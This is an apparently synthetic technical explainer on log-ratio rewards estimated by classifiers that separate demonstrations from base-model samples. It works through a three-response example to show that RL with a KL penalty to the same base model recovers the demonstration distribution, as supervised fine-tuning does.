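# Log-ratio rewards against a base model under KL-regularized policy optimization

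## Demonstrations, base models and KL-penalized training

A log-ratio reward scores a language model's response by taking the probability that a group of demonstrators would give it, dividing by the probability that the model would give it before training, and taking the logarithm of the result. The reward is positive if the demonstrators are more likely to give the response and negative if the model is. Trainers can estimate this reward from examples of good responses, without asking anyone to compare or grade outputs, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more frequent.

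Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Sometimes that copy is also the denominator of the log-ratio reward. The reward and the penalty then overlap, and it is no longer obvious what reinforcement learning adds over imitating the examples directly.

### A language model as a policy

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The product of these probabilities over a complete response y is π(y|x), the probability of that response given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule of this kind is called a policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) applies the term to language models, where the policy takes a prompt and produces a response,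 and a reward function r(x, y) assigns the pair a number. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls "astronomically small". Computations therefore use logarithms, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The base model, π0, is the language model before it trains on the demonstrations. In the simplest case, it has only been pretrained on web text, and its responses can be odd. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals. If someone trains a finished chat model on new demonstrations, the chat model is π0 for that round.

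A demonstration is a prompt paired with an expert's response, where the expert may be a person or a stronger model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The expert's response is a polite apology with a new deadline. A preference label for the same prompt also needs a second response, such as advice to tell the professor that the student was busy, and a mark showing which response is better.

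The demonstration distribution, pD(y|x), gives the probability that the demonstrators write response y to prompt x. Nobody can write this distribution down explicitly, and a trainer has only samples from it, often a single response per prompt.

Real response spaces are far too large to calculate by hand, so suppose one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. In the student's case, A might be the curt excuse, C the apology with a date, and B something in between.

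| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model π0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Demonstration distribution pD | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned model πS | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The base model, π0, mostly gives A, and the demonstrators, pD, give C half the time. The fine-tuned model, πS, is most of the way from π0 to pD but doesn't match pD, as might happen with a real model that had too little data or training time.

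### Supervised fine-tuning and the two directions of KL

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. In the example, fine-tuning lowers the loss from the base model's 1.615 to 1.060 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). No model can get below 1.030 on average, because the demonstrators' responses vary.

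The gap between a model's loss and that floor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p||q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert notes that people loosely call it a distance, which it isn't, since swapping the arguments changes the value:

KL(pD||π0) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.220 + 0 + 0.805 = 0.585

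KL(π0||pD) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.659 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.498

The first value equals the base model's excess loss, 1.615 minus 1.030. For the fine-tuned model the excess is about 0.03. Supervised fine-tuning thus minimizes the forward KL, KL(pD||π), which averages over the demonstrators' responses, while the reverse KL, KL(π||pD), averages over the policy's samples. Papers use these names differently (Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for a divergence whose first argument is the policy), so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name.

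The two directions differ most in how they treat missing responses. Suppose a policy never gives A and gives B and C with probabilities 0.375 and 0.625. Its forward KL is infinite, because the demonstrators give A a fifth of the time and the policy gives it zero probability. Its reverse KL is only 0.223, because reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, which never include A. For this reason, minimizing forward KL is usually described as spreading a model over everything the demonstrators do, and minimizing reverse KL as letting it settle on part of what they do. The difference matters when the model cannot match pD exactly. If it can, both divergences reach zero at π = pD.

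Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, identify supervised fine-tuning with behaviour cloning and explain why the reverse KL is harder to use. It requires log pD(y|x) for responses sampled from the policy, which a dataset of demonstrations does not contain. A classifier trained to tell demonstrations from model outputs can estimate it.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that returns one number for a prompt x and a response y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trainers fit it to preference labels by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They assume that the chance of a labeller choosing one response over another depends on the difference between the two rewards, with a lead of 1 corresponding to a 73% chance.

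Reinforcement learning then samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. For each prompt the standard objective to maximize is

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π||π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

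*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a reason for the KL penalty. If β is zero, the best policy for each prompt puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Milder forms of this collapse, with repetitive and less fluent text, had already appeared in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

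Learned rewards also have errors, and a policy optimized hard enough drifts toward them. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an extremely wrong answer. The penalty limits this drift because it grows when the policy raises the probability of responses that the reference model rarely gives.

To see how much depends on β, suppose response C earns a reward of 1, the other responses earn 0, and the base model is the reference.

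| Policy | Average reward | KL from π0 | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model π0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model πS | 0.4 | 0.347 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| C every time | 1.0 | 2.303 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

With the smaller β, always answering C scores much higher than the other two policies. With β = 1, it scores lowest of the three, and even the modest shift to πS increases the penalty more than the reward.

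Trainers estimate the penalty by sampling responses from the policy, rather than summing over all responses, and subtracting β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sample. Korbak and colleagues observe that this makes the whole objective an expected reward again, with a reward that changes as the policy changes. Under πS, with β = 1, a sampled C loses 1.386 because it is four times as frequent as in the base model, and a sampled A gains 0.693 because it is half as frequent. The average deduction under πS is the 0.347 in the table. Like the reverse KL, the penalty has the policy as its first argument, but it is easy to estimate because trainers can compute log-probabilities under both models.

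In current practice, the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, not the base model. The KL penalty is also optional. Lambert names several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed it because their rewards came from checking answers, which leaves less room for exploitation, and because they wanted long training runs with more exploration.

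### Why learn a reward from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning already uses demonstrations and is simpler than extracting a reward from them. The usual argument for extracting a reward starts with the cost of the alternative, human preference labels. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. Labels also become less useful as the model trains, since comparisons work best when the responses come from a recent version of it. Sun and van der Schaar add that preference labels are noisy, because both responses in a pair tend to come from the same model, and that owners of private data cannot always send it to outside annotators.

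Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than preference data, and by Lambert's figures a preference label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Cost is therefore a reason to use demonstrations only when good ones already exist, such as records of expert customer-support conversations, or when a stronger model can write them cheaply.

A better reason is that fine-tuning produces only a model, while a reward can also score responses that no demonstrator wrote. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) start from this reason in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They want a reward that a trainer can inspect, use to choose among candidate outputs, and optimize. They fitted two small classifiers, one for adult users and one for children, to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from responses by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used eight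 measured properties of each response, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. For each new prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the smaller model and kept the one with the highest score.

A judge model rated that response above a randomly chosen alternative in 58.2% of the 658 comparisons that did not end in a tie. The gain is real but modest, given that in their original task of telling demonstrations from model responses, the classifiers scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. They also point out that telling two sources apart is a different task from ranking responses from a single source.

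Some also hope that a learned reward will improve a model beyond its demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only by fine-tuning generally do worse than those that also go through reward learning and reinforcement learning, partly because the second stage explores good responses outside the fine-tuning data. But the reward in that comparison came from preference labels, which gave the second stage information that the demonstrations lacked. A reward learned only from the same demonstrations adds no such information, and for the log-ratio reward the effect of this can be worked out exactly.

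If the reward is log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x) and the KL penalty uses the same base model π0 with β = 1, the π0 terms cancel and the optimal policy is the demonstration distribution pD. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore has the same target as supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

*RLZero* (2024) contains a similar result outside language models, for agents that act over many steps, with an existing dataset of behaviour in place of the base model. In that setting, the penalty minus the log-ratio reward is an upper bound on the reverse KL from the agent's behaviour to the expert's.

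In the three-response example, the log-ratio rewards are log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for A, 0 for B and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for C. The optimal policy would always answer C if there were no penalty, but with the KL penalty to π0 at β = 1 it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same as the demonstrators.

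## How a classifier learns the log-ratio between demonstrations and base samples

A trainer who has only samples from pD must estimate the log-ratio reward. One way is to fit a second language model to the demonstrations and subtract the base model's log-probabilities from the second model's. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) argues against estimating the two probabilities separately, because for text the errors accumulate. A classifier trained to separate demonstrations from base-model responses avoids this problem, because the ratio can be computed directly from its output.

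### The optimal classifier

For each prompt in the demonstration set, the trainer samples a response from π0. Demonstrations get the label 1 and base samples the label 0. The classifier D(x, y) takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the response is a demonstration. It is typically a language model that outputs a single number, the logit s(x, y), which the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) converts to a probability. Training minimizes the logistic loss, which for one prompt is

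−E_{y~pD}[log D(x, y)] − E_{y~π0}[log(1 − D(x, y))].

Suppose the classifier is flexible enough to set D independently for every response. The loss is a sum over responses, and response y contributes

−pD(y|x) log D − π0(y|x) log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is zero when pD/D = π0/(1 − D), which gives

D*(x, y) = pD(y|x) / [pD(y|x) + π0(y|x)].

D* is a minimum because both terms are convex in D. Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives pD/π0, so the logit of the optimal classifier, log[D*/(1 − D*)], is log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x), the log-ratio reward.

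In the three-response example, C would appear about 50 times in 100 demonstrations and 10 times in 100 base samples. Of these 60 copies, 50 are demonstrations, so D* is 0.83, the odds are 5 to 1 and the logit is 1.61. A would appear about 20 times in the demonstrations and 60 times in the base samples, which gives a D* of 0.25 and a logit of −1.10. B is equally common in both sets and has a logit of 0.

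Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced this method for a different purpose, to fit unnormalized statistical models whose normalizing constant is impractical to compute. They generated noise from a known distribution and trained a logistic classifier to separate the data from the noise. Adding the log-density of the noise to the logit then gives the log-density of the data. In the longer journal version, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), they proved that with unlimited data the only optimum is the true density, provided that the noise has positive probability wherever the data does. The estimated density therefore integrates to one without any constraint in that limit.

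A log-ratio reward uses the same classifier as noise-contrastive estimation, with base samples as the noise, but does not add log π0 back afterward. In noise-contrastive estimation, different noise distributions lead to the same density, so a statistician can pick a convenient one. The negatives for a log-ratio reward must come from the base model, because samples from another model would give a different ratio.

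Sun and van der Schaar write their reward as log D − log(1 − D), the logit of D. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses the same quantity to train image generators, with real images as the demonstrations.

### Extra negatives and pairwise losses

Base samples are cheap, so a trainer may draw k of them for each demonstration. The second term of the loss then counts k times, and the same derivation gives

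D = pD / (pD + kπ0), with logit log(pD/π0) − log k.

Every logit falls by log k, which is 1.39 for k = 4. Subtracting log k from the score inside the logistic function during training removes this shift, so the score itself estimates the log-ratio. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, with a classifier trained on pairs of observations from an agent's random exploration of mazes.

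A trainer can also use the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual loss for preference labels, with the demonstration as the preferred response. For a demonstration y⁺ and a base sample y⁻ from the same prompt, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Take any two responses a and b. The pair has a as the demonstration and b as the base sample with probability pD(a)π0(b), and the other way round with probability pD(b)π0(a). The loss is lowest when the reward difference equals the log-odds of these two cases:

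r(a) − r(b) = log[pD(a)π0(b) / (pD(b)π0(a))] = log[pD(a)/π0(a)] − log[pD(b)/π0(b)].

The probability of drawing C from the demonstrations and A from the base model is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The odds are 15 to 1, and log 15 = 2.71 is the difference between the log-ratios of C and A, 1.61 and −1.10. The difference in log-ratios equals the log-odds for every pair, and it stays the same if we add any constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the log-ratio.

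Neither −log k nor c(x) changes the optimal policy. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so adding either term to the reward of every response to a prompt raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But c(x) makes rewards from different prompts incomparable, so a trainer can't use them to find the prompts on which the model does worst.

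*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares the binary loss with a ranking loss for models that depend on a context, such as a prompt. The ranking loss trains the model to pick the true response out of a group containing K negatives, and with K = 1 it is the Bradley–Terry loss. The binary loss has to fit the overall level of the scores for each context as well as the differences within it, and their proof that it converges to the right answer assumes the model can represent those levels. The ranking loss depends only on the differences and converges without this assumption.

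A large reward model can probably represent the levels well enough. A small one trained with the binary loss may distort its comparisons within a prompt to fit the levels, which is a reason to prefer the pairwise loss. Still, Ma and Collins note that earlier work on language models set the per-context constants to zero and got good results.

### Using log D as the reward

Some methods, including the one by Wiliński and colleagues, use log D as the reward instead of the logit. This changes the result with a KL penalty, but not when choosing the best of 16 candidates, because log D rises with the logit and so ranks the candidates in the same order.

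If β = 1 and π0 is the reference model, the optimal policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)). For r = log D, this is

π0 D = π0 pD / (pD + π0).

For A, B and C, the values are 0.150, 0.150 and 0.083. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The demonstrators give C half the time, more than twice as often as this policy does.

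The expression stays the same if pD and π0 swap places, so the policy is a compromise that favours neither distribution. It does not reach pD because log D can never exceed zero. A response that is 5 times as likely under the demonstrators has a log D of −0.18, and one that is 500 times as likely has a log D of −0.002. Their logits are 1.61 and 6.21.

| Reward | A | B | C | Optimal policy (A, B, C) |
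|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, 1 negative per demonstration | −1.10 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Logit, 4 negatives | −2.48 | −1.39 | 0.22 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| log D, 1 negative | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.18 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| log D, 4 negatives | −2.56 | −1.61 | −0.59 | 0.29, 0.37, 0.34 |

The number of negatives per demonstration, k, changes the policy when the reward is log D, though not when it is the logit. As k grows, D becomes small for every response, log D approaches log(pD/π0) − log k, and the policy approaches pD. With k = 100, the policy's probabilities are 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49.

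An upper limit on the reward can also be useful, since estimation error can't push a response's reward above it. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a bounded ratio for a related reason. With g = pD/π0, its relative ratio is 2g/(g + 1) = 2D, so its logarithm is log D + log 2.

The table gives policies for a classifier trained once, on base samples. Wiliński and colleagues instead retrain theirs during reinforcement learning on recent responses from the policy, so the reward changes with the policy.

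### Where the estimate fails

The derivation assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, a classifier can estimate the ratio poorly because the two sources are too easy to tell apart. In the three-response example, even the optimal classifier is right only 70% of the time, since both sources produce all three responses. This overlap makes the ratio measurable, because the classifier can compare how often each source produces the same response.

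*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives a simple example of what happens when the two sets of samples don't overlap. Two normal distributions with variance 1 are centred at m and −m, so the true log-ratio at x is 2mx, a line with slope 2m. With m = 3 and 100 samples from each distribution, a cut at zero will usually separate the samples perfectly, and making the line steeper then always lowers the loss. The fitted slope grows without limit, although the true slope is 6. In practice, the slope depends on when training stops or how strongly the trainer penalizes large weights. If the resulting logits are too large, they have the same effect as a smaller β, and the policy moves past the demonstration distribution.

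In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated the ratio well when the KL between the two distributions was below about 20 nats (units of KL with natural logarithms) and often failed badly when it was much larger. In one test, the estimate was far off even with a correctly specified model, a single parameter to fit and 10,000 samples. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

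The KL between two language models adds up over tokens, so it can easily exceed 20 nats for long responses. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, it reaches 20 nats in a response of 200 tokens. A typical demonstration is then roughly e^20, or 485 million, times as likely under the demonstrators as under the base model. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's condition on the noise formally holds, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, but this helps little if the base model almost never produces anything like a demonstration.

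Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions. They estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, which are harder for a classifier to separate, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy using Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) argues that these classifiers may be inaccurate when they score samples from the original distributions, because each is trained only on its own part of the chain. It proposes a single classifier with several classes instead. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments. Building the chain may be harder for text, because their method for discrete data combines parts of two samples, and a response that starts as one answer and ends as another would be easy for a classifier to spot.

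A shortage of demonstrations is harder to fix, because base samples can't replace them. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculated the large-sample estimation error for a favourable case, in which the noise closely resembles the data and the model is already normalized. The mean squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. Even with unlimited base samples, the classifier can at best match maximum-likelihood training on the same demonstrations, and the remaining error depends on how many demonstrations there are. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* also cites experiments in which very unequal sample sizes or poor overlap led to severely biased ratios from binary classifiers.

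Surface features make the overlap problem worse. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which of five chat models had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice accounted for much of this and markdown formatting for some of it. Accuracy stayed well above chance after another model had summarized the texts, but was only slightly above chance when the texts came from a single model under different sampling settings. A classifier that compares a strong model's demonstrations with a weaker model's responses can therefore succeed largely by recognizing which model wrote each text.

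The log-ratio includes differences in style, and a policy that reproduced pD exactly would copy the demonstrators' style too. But if style alone separates the training samples, the classifier can bring its loss close to zero while learning little else. Sun and van der Schaar expect the resulting reward model to favour particular verbs or response formats over the qualities that the demonstrations were meant to teach. To avoid this, they use outputs of the fine-tuned model as the positive examples instead of the demonstrations.

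Beltran-Velez and colleagues give the classifier only the features that a separately trained, frozen image encoder extracts. This makes the ratio easier to estimate and hides many irrelevant artifacts, but it also changes the target. They prove that the optimal policy is then the smallest change to the base model, measured by KL(π||π0), that gives the features the same distribution as in the data. Suppose the features in the three-response example show only whether a response is curt, so that B and C look the same. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. It is curt exactly as often as the demonstrators are, but B is still three times as likely as C, as in the base model.

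### What a caption reward learned about length and authorship

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tested these ideas on reward models for text about images. Their positives were image captions from the web. Most negatives were edited copies of the same captions, for example with a fence's colour changed from red to blue. The reward was a linear function of a frozen vision-language model's internal activations. They trained this function with a Bradley–Terry loss that compared every positive in a batch of eight with every negative.

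The paper proves that, for comparisons between a caption and an edited version of a different caption, the optimal score is a multiple of log(p/q) plus a constant, where p is the distribution of the positives and q is that of the negatives. The constant is the same for all prompts because the comparisons run across prompts. The multiple is ten with the paper's settings. Unlike the added constant, it would change the optimal policy unless the trainer divided it out.

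The proof assumes that the score can be any function and that positives and negatives can occur in the same places. Neither assumption holds exactly in the experiments, since the model is linear and some negatives are captions of other images. One in eight comparisons is also between a caption and its own edited copy, which the result does not cover. In a small worked example, these comparisons reduce the optimal gap between two responses from log 16 to log 11. Base samples do not cause this particular problem, because the trainer draws them independently of the demonstration for a given prompt.

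The optimal score measures how much more likely a response is among the positives than among the negatives, so correctness affects it only if correct responses are more common in one set than in the other. In Li and colleagues' example, the negatives are captions of other images. If captions are correct equally often in both sets, correctness cancels out of the ratio and the score reflects only whether the topic fits the image. Similarly, a log-ratio reward favours correct answers only where the demonstrators give them more often than the base model does.

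The reward depended on length even though Li and colleagues had largely controlled for it. About two thirds of their pairs had exactly equal lengths, and across the whole set the negatives were only about 5% shorter. On the safety category of the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench, the reward built on a 2-billion-parameter model chose the right response 99.8% of the time, while the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model did so only 19% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to length. In a related set of runs, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one, although the negatives were made the same way.

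Nothing in the loss forces the weight on length to be zero, so its sign can depend on the underlying model. Matching the overall distribution of lengths between positives and negatives would not be enough to remove length from the ratio. In one example, long responses are equally common among positives and negatives, but the ratio is 4 for some combinations of content and length and 1/4 for others. Length drops out only if positives and negatives with the same content have the same distribution of lengths.

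Li and colleagues also trained a reward to favor human captions over a model's own captions for the same images, which is close to comparing demonstrations with base samples. It chose the right response on Multimodal RewardBench only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. When it selected among 16 captions from a model, its selections mentioned objects missing from the image more often than random selections did in all four settings tested (42.2% versus 37.0% in one setting). The reward had learned to tell human captions from model captions, which did not help it judge captions that were all written by a model.

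## Why the KL penalty cancels the base model and leaves imitation

Suppose the reward is the exact log-ratio, without the distortions from length and authorship that a real classifier picks up. With a KL penalty to the base model at β = 1, the best policy is then the demonstration distribution. One proof solves for the best policy under any reward and then substitutes the log-ratio. Another rearranges the objective and also applies to suboptimal policies.

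### Solving for the best policy

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The trainer wants the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)]

and sum to one. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the sum, the derivative with respect to π(y) is zero when

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π0(y)] − β − μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every response, log[π(y)/π0(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

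π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This maximum is unique because the objective is strictly concave. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the same formula for any generative model. The optimal policy multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

For the log-ratio reward with β = 1, that factor is exp(log[pD(y)/π0(y)]) = pD(y)/π0(y). Multiplying it by π0(y) leaves pD(y), and Z is 1 because the demonstrators' probabilities already sum to one. In the three-response example:

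A: 0.6 × exp(−1.10) = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2

B: 0.3 × exp(0) = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

C: 0.1 × exp(1.61) = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

For any other β, the trainer has to multiply the log-ratio by β to get the same result, because the formula divides the reward by β. At β = 0.1, the rewards for A, B and C would be −0.110, 0 and 0.161, and dividing by 0.1 restores the original values. If the trainer changes β without rescaling the reward, the optimum moves away from pD.

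*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the scaled reward in a simple model of forgetting, where the reference policy and the target are mixtures of the same two normal distributions in different proportions. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference policy produces less often than the target does, and negative for those it produces more often. The optimal policy has exactly the target's proportions.

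### Rearranging the objective

At β = 1 both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they can go under one average:

E_π[log pD(y) − log π0(y)] − E_π[log π(y) − log π0(y)] = E_π[log pD(y) − log π(y)] = −KL(π||pD).

The term log π0(y) enters the objective through both the reward and the penalty, with opposite signs, so it cancels. This leaves the negative reverse KL to the demonstration distribution, which reaches its maximum of zero only when π = pD.

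| Policy | Average reward | KL from π0 | Objective | Reverse KL to pD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model π0 | −0.498 | 0 | −0.498 | 0.498 |
| Fine-tuned model πS | 0.314 | 0.347 | −0.032 | 0.032 |
| Demonstration distribution pD | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0 | 0 |
| C every time | 1.609 | 2.303 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

Apart from rounding, the objective is the average reward minus the KL from π0, and it always equals the negative of the last column. Always answering C earns nearly three times the average reward of pD but has a lower objective than the untrained base model.

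The same cancellation happens for each sampled response. When πS samples A, the reward is −1.099 and the penalty is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.693. Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves −0.405, which is log(0.2/0.3). This compares the demonstrators with the current policy and does not depend on the base model. B nets zero and C nets 0.223, so training moves probability from A to C. Once the policy reaches pD, every response nets zero and there is no gain from making any response more frequent.

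Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work through this derivation in reverse in *Learning beyond Teacher*. They start from on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities on responses the student wrote, with the reverse KL from student to teacher as the loss. They then add and subtract the log-probability under a third model, which gives reinforcement learning with a log-ratio reward and an equally weighted KL penalty. The third model can be any model because the two terms containing it cancel.

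Korbak and colleagues showed that, for a general reward, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π||π*). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, since log Z does not depend on the policy, a policy's average reward minus its penalty shows how close it is to the optimum, up to an unknown constant. This makes it a sensible score for comparing training methods. With an exact log-ratio reward, the constant is zero, so the score is minus the reverse KL to the demonstrators.

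### What the result depends on

The base model must give some probability to every response that the demonstrators give. Suppose it never gives C and divides its responses 60 to 40 between A and B. No finite reward can make the policy give C, because the formula multiplies C's base probability, which is zero, by a finite factor. The optimum then keeps the demonstrators' proportions between A and B, giving them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

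Language models formally meet this condition, although sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can break it. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the policy samples. If the base model gives a response once in a million samples, training may never sample it, however high its reward.

The ratio must also be exact. If the estimated reward is too high by e(y), the optimum at β = 1 is proportional to pD(y) exp(e(y)), so the error multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(e(y)). The penalty determines how strongly the error counts but doesn't correct it. If the classifier overrates C by 0.5, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.15, 0.23 and 0.62. Errors on rare responses are more worrying. If the demonstrators give a bad response once in a thousand times and the classifier overrates it by 5, the optimal policy gives it 13%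 of the time. Few copies of such a response appear in the training data, so an error of this size could easily go unnoticed until reinforcement learning makes the response common.

The base model π0 cancels only if it both supplies the negatives and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. If the reference is a different model, π_ref, the optimum is proportional to pD(y) π_ref(y)/π0(y).

The derivation also assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real model can represent only some distributions. If pD is not among them, reinforcement learning approaches the representable distribution with the lowest reverse KL, while supervised fine-tuning approaches the one with the lowest forward KL.

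Finally, the policy reaches pD only if the optimization finishes. If it stops early, the rearranged objective measures the remaining distance. For example, moving from π0 to πS raises the objective from −0.498 to −0.032 and lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. Errors in the gradient are more troublesome than early stopping. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an unbiased estimate of the KL penalty can still produce a biased gradient, depending on how the training code uses it, and that biased configurations can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. A biased gradient is generally not zero at pD, so training would keep changing the policy even if it reached pD.

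### The demonstrators' errors stay in

The optimal policy gives each response as often as the demonstrators do, including the bad ones. In the example, it sends the curt excuse, A, a fifth of the time, even though A has a negative reward.

Suppose that 5% of the demonstrations for some prompt contain a particular arithmetic mistake and that the base model makes it 20% of the time. The log-ratio reward is log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, so training makes the mistake rarer. The KL penalty on the mistake falls as it becomes rarer, and also reaches −1.39 when the rate is 5%. The reward minus the penalty is then zero, as it is for every correct answer, so training doesn't reduce the mistake further. If the base model had made the mistake only 1% of the time, the reward would have been 1.61, and reinforcement learning would have made the mistake five times as common.

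The same holds for a group of demonstrators. If a careless writer contributed a tenth of the responses, a tenth of the policy's responses will imitate that writer's. A trainer can remove bad demonstrations before training the classifier, but removing them helps supervised fine-tuning just as much.

### The same optimum by a different algorithm

When the model can reach pD, reinforcement learning on a log-ratio reward has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning. They are still different algorithms, and they approach that optimum differently because they average over different responses.

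To see this, suppose the model has one adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Starting from the base model, the two gradients on the scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

For supervised fine-tuning, the gradient is pD − π, so B's score does not change because B already has the right probability. For reinforcement learning, the gradient is π(y) times the amount by which the response's net reward exceeds the average. The average is −0.498 at the start, so B's net reward of zero is above average and its score rises, though later training has to undo this. C's score rises only half as fast as under supervised fine-tuning because the policy produces C only a tenth of the time.

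The supervised gradient is much larger than the reinforcement learning gradient for responses the policy rarely gives. If the demonstrators give a response half the time and the policy gives it once in a million, the supervised gradient is about 0.5 and the reinforcement learning gradient is tens of thousands of times smaller. This is because supervised training learns from the demonstration directly, while reinforcement learning can reinforce a response only after the model produces it.

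Without further assumptions about the models, training a reward model first also doesn't extract more from a limited set of demonstrations than maximum likelihood does. Suppose a prompt has ten demonstrations: one A, four B and five C. With unlimited base samples, an unrestricted classifier learns the ratios 0.1/0.6, 0.4/0.3 and 0.5/0.1. Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities gives an optimal policy of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which are the frequencies in the dataset. An unrestricted model trained by maximum likelihood on the same demonstrations learns the same probabilities.

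Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence for preference data in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Learning a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as direct maximum likelihood if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and both training stages reach their exact optimum. With a KL penalty to a reference policy, they also assume that the model can represent the best policy. They point out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. So if the two methods give different results in practice, the difference must come from how the models generalize or how well the optimization works.

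### The result for single tokens

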